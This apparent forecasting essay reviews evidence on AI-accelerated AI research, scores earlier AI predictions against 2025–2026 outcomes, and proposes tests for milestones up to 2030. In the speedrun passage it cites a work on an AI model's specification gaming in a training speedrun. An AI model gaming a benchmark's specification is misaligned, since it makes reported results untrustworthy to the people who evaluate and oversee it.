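OpenAI's figures raise a similar problem. Published estimates range from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday. An agent that succeeds once in four attempts has put in four attempts' worth of effort for one result. Agents also do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as watching a training run all night. Such work is useful, but it adds much less to progress than the same number of days from a good researcher.

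Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees' work changes with experience. They start with tasks someone else specified, later design their own approach to a goal, and eventually decide which problems are worth solving. Counts of code and agent hours mostly measure the work done in the early stages. A company could automate that work completely and still have to wait for its senior researchers to choose the next experiment.

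### Tests of research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model then was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempt.

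Waiting time keeps a 12-fold uplift from producing a 12-fold speed-up, but a shortage of computing power matters less if AI needs fewer than half as many experiments to learn the same thing. However, eight tasks is a small sample, and a company's most important decisions concern training runs that are far too expensive for an evaluator to repeat. An AI could be excellent at choosing small experiments and still misjudge which results will hold at a much larger scale.

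Speedruns, which are public contests to train a model as quickly as possible, provide another test. Anyone can see each improvement and judge whether it was a new idea or a minor adjustment. In April METR classified the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a small language model.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar test with an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments, such as cutting a training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, a saving of 7–14%, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. This is a change in the kind of contribution AI makes, but unlike most research, a speedrun has a clear goal and gives a result within minutes.

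In speedruns, an agent may do well on a small budget but then run out of ideas while people keep improving. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, published by METR in July, surveys ways to compare agents with people as spending rises. One natural measure is an expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which people get better results for the same money. If that budget grew quickly, AI would be moving from cheap adjustments towards the sustained research that companies spend the most on.

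METR has also run trials with software developers. In the first, from 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still instructive. They thought they were about 1.5 times as fast as they were. An error of the same proportion would reduce the Anthropic employees' 12-fold uplift to eight-fold, which is still enormous.

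The later trial, which gave an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, had other problems besides developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

METR's newest study design compares a newer model with an older one, so no participant has to give up AI. In a pilot described in its research notes in November, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. This measures how much a better model helps, which is what a feedback loop depends on, but not the total benefit of AI. A script's running time is also much easier to improve and score than a research program.

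### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. When METR's study came out, Zvi quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

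The statement is evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research a great deal. It is weaker evidence that AI has already done so, because the company specifically declined to base its decision on any speedup so far. Five days earlier, McCandlish had written that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say by how much.

### What data from 2027 could settle

Benchmark scores should show by the end of 2027 whether the acceleration has lasted. The table starts from the older rate of 15.5 AECI points a year and covers the 14 months from October 2026 to December 2027.

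| Pace after October 2026 | Points gained by December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 18 |
| Stays at 1.9 times the old rate | 34 |
| Starts at 1.9 times the old rate and doubles over a year | 53 |

The rows are 16 to 19 points apart, about twice the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model should not be enough to make one row's result look like another's. A gain near 18 points would be a serious problem for forecasts that rely on METR's study, while one near 53 would be hard to reconcile with the view that research will speed up only slowly. Anthropic would have to include its unreleased models, since an outsider who saw only the public ones could mistake a delayed release for a slowdown.

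We could not identify the cause from the scores alone. A company could find out more by giving randomly chosen research teams its newest model a few months later than the others, then comparing what the teams discovered. It would also need to publish how quickly its experimental compute, staff and spending on data had grown. If Google and OpenAI did the same, we could see whether the companies that had automated the most had also accelerated the most.

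METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used a stricter test. It asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. At Todd's figure of 12-fold growth a year, effective compute grows about three-million-fold in six years, so matching that in two years would require growth of about 1,700-fold a year. The last two-year period that could qualify begins in January 2027. If progress in 2027 is only twice the 2018 to 2024 rate, progress in 2028 would have to be four times that rate.

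## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Until data from 2027 are available to test the current forecasts directly, one way to decide which forecasters to believe is to check their earlier predictions. Most groups underestimated how fast AI would improve in 2025 and 2026, especially at mathematics. But several company leaders and well-known scientists named dates that were too early.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

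The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
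| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

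The forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing Cybench trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might bring unwelcome attention.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered after that had much less progress left to predict, so the median forecast of 40%, though accurate, is a little less impressive than it looks.

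The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

These respondents were unusual in that half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Those who expected it after 2030 did about as well as the rest, and if anything slightly better, so the group's good record does not clearly favor short timelines.

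### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. The experts answer five or six questions a month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same ones.

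In mid-2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel and was more optimistic than most of it, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October. For the end of 2026, he had predicted 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. By the end of 2025, models had already passed 32% on FrontierMath and scored 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro.

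Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, forecast the FrontierMath result far more accurately than the expert panel did. In July 2025, traders in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 57% chance that a model would reach 80% by the end of 2026. By October 2025, traders in a similar market, *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, put the chance at 41%. Both markets were small.

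LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon looked too low even sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May, when the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

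The size of the experts' error suggests that they extrapolated METR's 2019–2025 trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies the same rate. At the faster rate METR had found for the years since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon would have reached almost six hours, close to Todd's prediction of six.

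He had made the same mistake a year earlier. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster at Redwood Research also leaned towards the slower trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reversed direction the following year, after Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 each beat expectations.

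Revenue beat most forecasts too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies may be too high. Of the five forecasts he scored, two were much too low, and the outcomes of the other three fell within his stated ranges.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

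The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

Researchers' forecasts had not been getting closer to the right answer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives a wait of 27 years in the 2023 round of the survey, or until about 2050. The date then moved roughly four years later, to 2054, while the date for HLMI moved five years earlier. The 2054 date is also 12 years after the same survey's date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two dates can be reconciled, since a machine could be better than any mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that none of them has solved.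 But it seems more likely that respondents answered each question without thinking about the other.

Few people did better. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

LEAP also asked about the Millennium problems, and its median expert put the chance at about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has accepted it. Clay waits at least two years after publication, so Mayland gave AI only a 2% chance by 2027. His forecast will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 even though AI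 solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. Clay took seven years to accept the only earlier solution, so LEAP's question for 2030 could also resolve as "no".

Mayland's 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median. His main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, who had said at the start of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI did so first, about 20 months after his remark. Taking the remark literally would have produced a more accurate forecast than dismissing it as company hype.

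### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months predicting threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

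| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were two to four times as close on every row. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and together they favor the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only independent results would justify that.

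The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. They seem to have been more optimistic about technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

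Several of the tournament's forecasts are still open. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. AI experts gave 9%, but only five of them answered. The superforecasters' median forecast for a weaker milestone, an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2060.

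Accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views about risks by 2100, so the short-range results don't help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

### AI 2027 as a pace of progress

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. When they published it in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took six months instead of two, so on this measure events moved at a third of the predicted pace.

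In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Without first grouping the predictions by category, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%, but they considered those figures a worse guide. By August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%.

The scenario was too optimistic about company value, SWE-bench, and how much AI would help AI research by the end of 2025. The authors later decided that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had thought, so their revised estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting level. The scenario's revenue forecasts were too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

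The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 36 months, until spring 2028. At 70%, it would take about 46 months, until early 2029, and at the original 65%, it would take until mid-2029.

These dates are based on the assumption that the later parts of the scenario will stretch by the same factor as the earlier ones, which grading the earlier parts cannot establish. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends. Someone who expected those trends to continue but thought AI would never speed up its own research much could have made similar predictions and received a similar grade. The scenario's most distinctive claims are about 2027 and have not yet been tested.

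The grade also depends on which version of the forecast the authors compare with reality. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error.

### Predictions that were too early

Anyone who believed every confident claim about AI would also have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by August. It grades one as a success, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and four as failures. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code.

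The fourth failure dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and hospitals still don't have enough. This growth doesn't show whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists, but a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of staff either way.

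Five predictions are too few for a success rate, and the ledger includes only the most publicized ones, which are likely to be extreme. Some of the failed predictions nearly came true. By 2026, AI was writing more than 90% of the new code at Amodei's own company. Todd found that what AI company leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for longer forecasts, but if it did, a milestone promised in two years would take two to six.

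A larger set of forecasts comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its authors count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. In the latest group, only two of ten were correct.

Most of the wrong predictions got the direction right but expected events too soon. In 2018 the authors predicted that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, and by 2022 chips were at the center of it. The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can object. A score of 48% would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, but the predictions have no probabilities attached, so we can't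 tell whether the result is good or poor.

### Benchmarks and real-world effects

A common summary of these records is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's effects on the world. Some of the evidence comes from an earlier Metaculus tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in supercomputers and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

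The first half of the rule has held up well since then, with SWE-bench as an exception. The AI Digest readers were close on two other benchmarks, but nearly all the large errors have been underestimates.

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue in both 2025 and 2026, and even the forecast in *AI 2027* was too low. According to Todd, most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Among the 2025 questions, the only clear overestimate was of public concern about AI.

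The results fit somewhat better with a division between what AI companies and their customers can do by themselves, such as training a better model or paying for one, and what requires many other people to act. Forecasters have expected too little of the first and too much, too soon, of the second. The State of AI Report scored 75% on its predictions about what AI companies would do, 63% on research, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, counting partial successes as half. Hinton's forecast about hospitals also fits. The division rests on few cases, including only four predictions each about investment and geopolitics. If it holds, the greater risk is that forecasts of automated research inside AI companies are too late and that forecasts of mass unemployment are too early.

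### Overconfidence

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For questions with numerical answers, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. A few months later, in *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) concluded that these readers were probably overconfident.

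It was too early to grade the answers, but ranges can show overconfidence before anyone knows the result. Suppose half of the readers say AI will solve 10 to 30 theorems and the other half say 50 to 80. Whatever happens, at least half of the ranges will miss the result, when only a tenth should. Optimists and sceptics are both overconfident here, because neither group's range allows for the other being right.

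The results of the Metaculus tournament show the same fault. When its forecasters expected too much, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Combining many people's forecasts helps because the combined range includes their disagreements. Alexander found that the pooled 90% ranges from the 2016 survey of AI researchers had failed only once by early 2023, on the video game Angry Birds. In LEAP, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total spread in forecasts, so a reader who relies on one expert's range sees much less uncertainty than the panel's forecasts contain.

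### How much weight a record can bear

For benchmarks and revenue over the next year or two, people who follow AI closely and extend its recent trends deserve more weight than superforecasters or the wider field of AI researchers. It is harder to say whose record matters for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), because no forecast of that has been resolved yet.

Dozens of resolved questions also provide less evidence about forecasters' skill than their number suggests, because the outcomes were correlated. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity together, and the same models brought in the revenue. Someone who guessed in 2024 that these methods would work well could have been right on every question. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would have looked accurate on the same questions, and we would draw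 the opposite conclusion about whom to trust.

The choice of people and predictions also biases the results. AI Digest's respondents came mainly from its newsletter and its followers on X, so most were probably already interested in AI. Hassabis's and Schmidt's remarks about mathematics are easy to find now because they turned out well. A fair test would need a record, made before 2026 began, of everything company leaders said about that year.

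LEAP was designed to provide that kind of record, and its forecasts for 2027 and 2030 should be more informative than any that have resolved so far. Some of its experts' median forecasts follow.

| Question | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% in late 2024 | 7.3% in 2027, 20% in 2030 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | about 4% in late 2024 | 18% in 2030 |
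| US electricity used for AI | about 1% in 2025 | 7% in 2030 |
| 80% time horizon of eight hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | by 2030 |

The time horizon forecast already looks too late. METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, and even at the old doubling time of seven months, it would reach eight hours around February 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 would then be too late as well.

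Self-driving cars could produce the opposite error. To reach 7.3% in 2027, their share of trips has to triple every year for three years. Mayland assumed it would double every year, because companies have to win approval and build fleets one city at a time. That gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

LEAP's experts also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. By their definition, AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If most of the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel also expected a FrontierMath score of 75% in 2030.

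## Milestones for 2027 to 2030 and who decides whether they are met

Most predictions for 2025 and 2026 were easy to grade because a benchmark score or a revenue figure settled them. The main predictions for 2027 to 2030 are about what AI can do inside a few companies, and many of these predictions have no agreed judge.

### What each view expects, and by when

The first table shows what people with each view expect by five dates. An expectation is marked "stated" if someone with that view has said it, and "inferred" if it follows from their other claims.

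| Date | 2027 view | 2030 view | Decades-out view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Automated Coder (AC) arrives at about this time (stated). Coding uplift is about 5 (inferred). | The 80% time horizon reaches about 15 hours (inferred). | Companies still need their software engineers (inferred). |
| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has probably arrived, and TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of having arrived (stated). | AI does most of the coding, but people still direct the research (inferred). | AI can do at most seven of the ten tasks in Gary Marcus's bet (stated). |
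| March 2028 | AI already does more than OpenAI's goal for this date requires (inferred). | AI runs some projects, but people choose most of them (inferred). | OpenAI misses its goal, or meets only a weak version (inferred). |
| End of 2028 | Having nothing close to SAR would be a surprise (stated by Zvi). | The current drivers of progress have kept working (stated). Frontier companies earn over $1 trillion a year (inferred). | People still choose and judge research projects (inferred). |
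| End of 2030 | TED-AI has existed for some time (inferred). | The "moment of truth" of 2028 to 2032 is half over (stated). | AI's transformative effects are still decades away (stated by Narayanan and Kapoor). |

| Date | Who could measure it | What would count against each view |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | METR, and companies surveying their staff | An uplift still near 2 counts against the 2027 view. AC counts against the decades-out view. |
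| End of 2027 | An evaluator with access to the companies; the judges of Marcus's bet | No AC counts heavily against the 2027 view. SAR counts heavily against the decades-out view and less heavily against the 2030 view. |
| March 2028 | OpenAI, unless it accepts an outside judge | Failing a strict test counts against the 2027 view. Passing one counts against the decades-out view. |
| End of 2028 | Auditors, for revenue; METR and Epoch AI, for capabilities | Revenue far below $1 trillion and stalled benchmarks count against the 2030 view. |
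| End of 2030 | Government statisticians; expert panels such as LEAP | No TED-AI counts against the 2027 view and, less heavily, the 2030 view. A jump in economic growth counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. |

The uplift of 5 comes from extending Kokotajlo's August estimates to the end of June 2027. The revenue figure assumes threefold annual growth from $100 billion in September 2026, the slower of the two growth rates that lead to Todd's $10 trillion.

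Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, before any date in the table, but did not define the term exactly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all and tries to restate it so that it could be proved false. It also expresses a wish that Anthropic had made predictions for the period before powerful AI arrives, and calls the forecast unlikely to come true.

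Economic forecasts have clearer rules. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person stake $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to gain if it thinks the chance of such growth is above 20%. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession isn't enough. If GDP per person fell by 10% and then rose by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above the old peak.

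Even a bet this clear provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive. The median forecast from the 35 people who had answered Metaculus's question about world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. If they are right, Moll could win even if AGI arrives by 2030.

Some sceptics have also named economic conditions they expect to hold. *zeshen's Shortform* discusses one such list, "Freddie's bet", which includes a college wage premium that stays above 30%, a top 1% that receives less than 35% of income, and a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) below 0.60. zeshen sides with the sceptic on nearly every item, yet expects AI to beat benchmarks faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. For someone with that view, only the economic results would count as evidence.

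### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set two goals in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that OpenAI might "totally fail". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the intern would significantly accelerate human research.

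The description became more specific in March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described a system that would take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself". Pachocki told Heaven that people would be able to give it tasks that take a person a few days.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defines an intern as an AI that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

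| | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | An assistant at an intern's level | Works on specific problems by itself | Works under human direction |
| Length of task | None given | A few days | Includes some of a few days |
| Effect on research | Significantly accelerates it | None given | Many staff have the impression that it helps meaningfully |
| Success rate required | None given | None given | None given |

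The change from "by itself" to "under human direction" makes the goal easier, but it isn't unreasonable. Human interns work under direction too, and Pachocki had explained part of the standard well before the deadline. In a spring interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long the system can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. For 2026, he expected a system that could carry out a particular idea for improving a model, but not one that could act on "Go solve alignment".

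The missing success rate is a bigger problem. A system that completes one three-day task in a hundred could still be said to carry out "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". In September, OpenAI gave no success rates for tasks longer than eight hours, and even on tasks of four to eight hours, the agents often needed human help to succeed. If we extend the curve through OpenAI's October success rates to tasks of 24 working hours, agents would complete about 18% of them without help. This estimate goes well beyond the data, but it suggests that an AI intern left alone for three days would usually fail.

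OpenAI did have evidence that the agents were useful. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. But high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what to do while several agents each take a limited piece of the work.

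OpenAI met the definition it published in September, and arguably the loose one from October 2025. It has not shown that it met the March 2026 version. Nobody outside the company had to confirm this, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported it in OpenAI's terms.

### A stricter rule for March 2028

The second goal has started to change in the same way. In October 2025, Pachocki described a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. Heaven's article described a system that would tackle problems too large or complex for people. By September 2026, OpenAI was aiming for a researcher that "can work under human supervision". Altman had promised to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, but the September announcement contains no test.

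OpenAI already has the beginnings of one. It sorts its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing it, building the code and data, running experiments, analyzing them, and communicating the results. An intern can work mainly in the middle phases, but a researcher should be able to handle all six. A rule based on this could read as follows.

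- OpenAI names the system by 31 March 2028 and doesn't change it afterwards. The system may consist of many agents, and the public need not have access to it.
- An outside evaluator draws 20 projects at random from those that OpenAI's research teams plan to start. Each should take a skilled researcher at least a month.
- The system gets a goal of one or two sentences and a fixed computing budget. It chooses its own experiments, and people may intervene only to stop something unsafe.
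- OpenAI researchers attempt the same projects with the same budget, using AI no newer than September 2026.
- Three judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI picks one judge, the evaluator picks another, and those two pick the third.
- The system passes if its work is at least as good on 10 of the 20 projects. The judges publish the count by 30 September 2028, even if the projects themselves stay secret.
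- If OpenAI declines the test, the result is "not shown", whatever the company announces.

The number of projects matters because a weak system can pass by luck. A system that matched the researchers only 35% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing. With five projects and a pass mark of three, its chance would be 24%.

Allowing the researchers to use older AI is a compromise. By 2028 hardly anyone will be used to working without AI, and METR has already had trouble recruiting developers willing to do so. Allowing older AI makes the test somewhat harder than a comparison with unaided people.

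Passing would not prove that OpenAI had a SAR, because a SAR would have to do more than match the company's own staff on half of their projects. So a forecaster who thinks SAR will arrive in 2027 should expect a comfortable pass. Todd could accept either result. Someone who expects research to need people for decades should expect a clear failure, and could say now how many successes among the 20 projects would change their mind.

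### Metaculus's AGI questions

Metaculus wrote its rules before the outcome was known, and OpenAI has no say in how Metaculus applies them. Metaculus's two main AGI questions are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and the harder *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both were still open on 26 October 2026.

| Question | Earlier medians | Median in October 2026 | Middle half of the forecast |
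|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | December 2026 (as of December 2024) | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | April 2030 (as of February 2025), about 2033 (as of early 2026) | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

The easier question requires one system to pass several tests and explain how it works. The Decoder lists two of the tests: solving the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture without explicit training, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Passing these tests could be hard to confirm even for AI that has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Companies don't publish everything their models trained on, so an outsider can't easily show that a model had no training on the exam. A company also has little to gain by proving that its best model can explore every room of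 an old video game.

The forecast contains a sign of this problem. In late October, forecasters were giving a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their answers. Others may think a suitable system already exists but has not been tested. If they are right, the date the question resolves will depend on when somebody tests it.

The harder question combines a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person, with tests of general knowledge, programming and robotics, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Most of the disputed forecasts don't involve robotics. An AI could beat top experts at every kind of office work, and so count as TED-AI, while the question stayed open because no robot was good enough. The question could also resolve too early, because an AI that passed all four tests might still be unable to do a job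 from beginning to end.

Metaculus's forecasts also fit together badly. Its users expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Their median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median date for the first general AI. Adding medians is only a rough method, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the most likely explanation is that forecasters have a particular set of tests in mind when they answer one question and a broad idea of AI when they answer the other.

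We would therefore learn little about SAR if the easier question resolved in 2027. If the harder question resolved by the end of 2028, that would be evidence against the decades-out view. If it were still open then, we would need to know which test was preventing it from resolving.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose tasks much closer to the ordinary meaning of general intelligence, and left the scoring to people. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on 30 December 2024 that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

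- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

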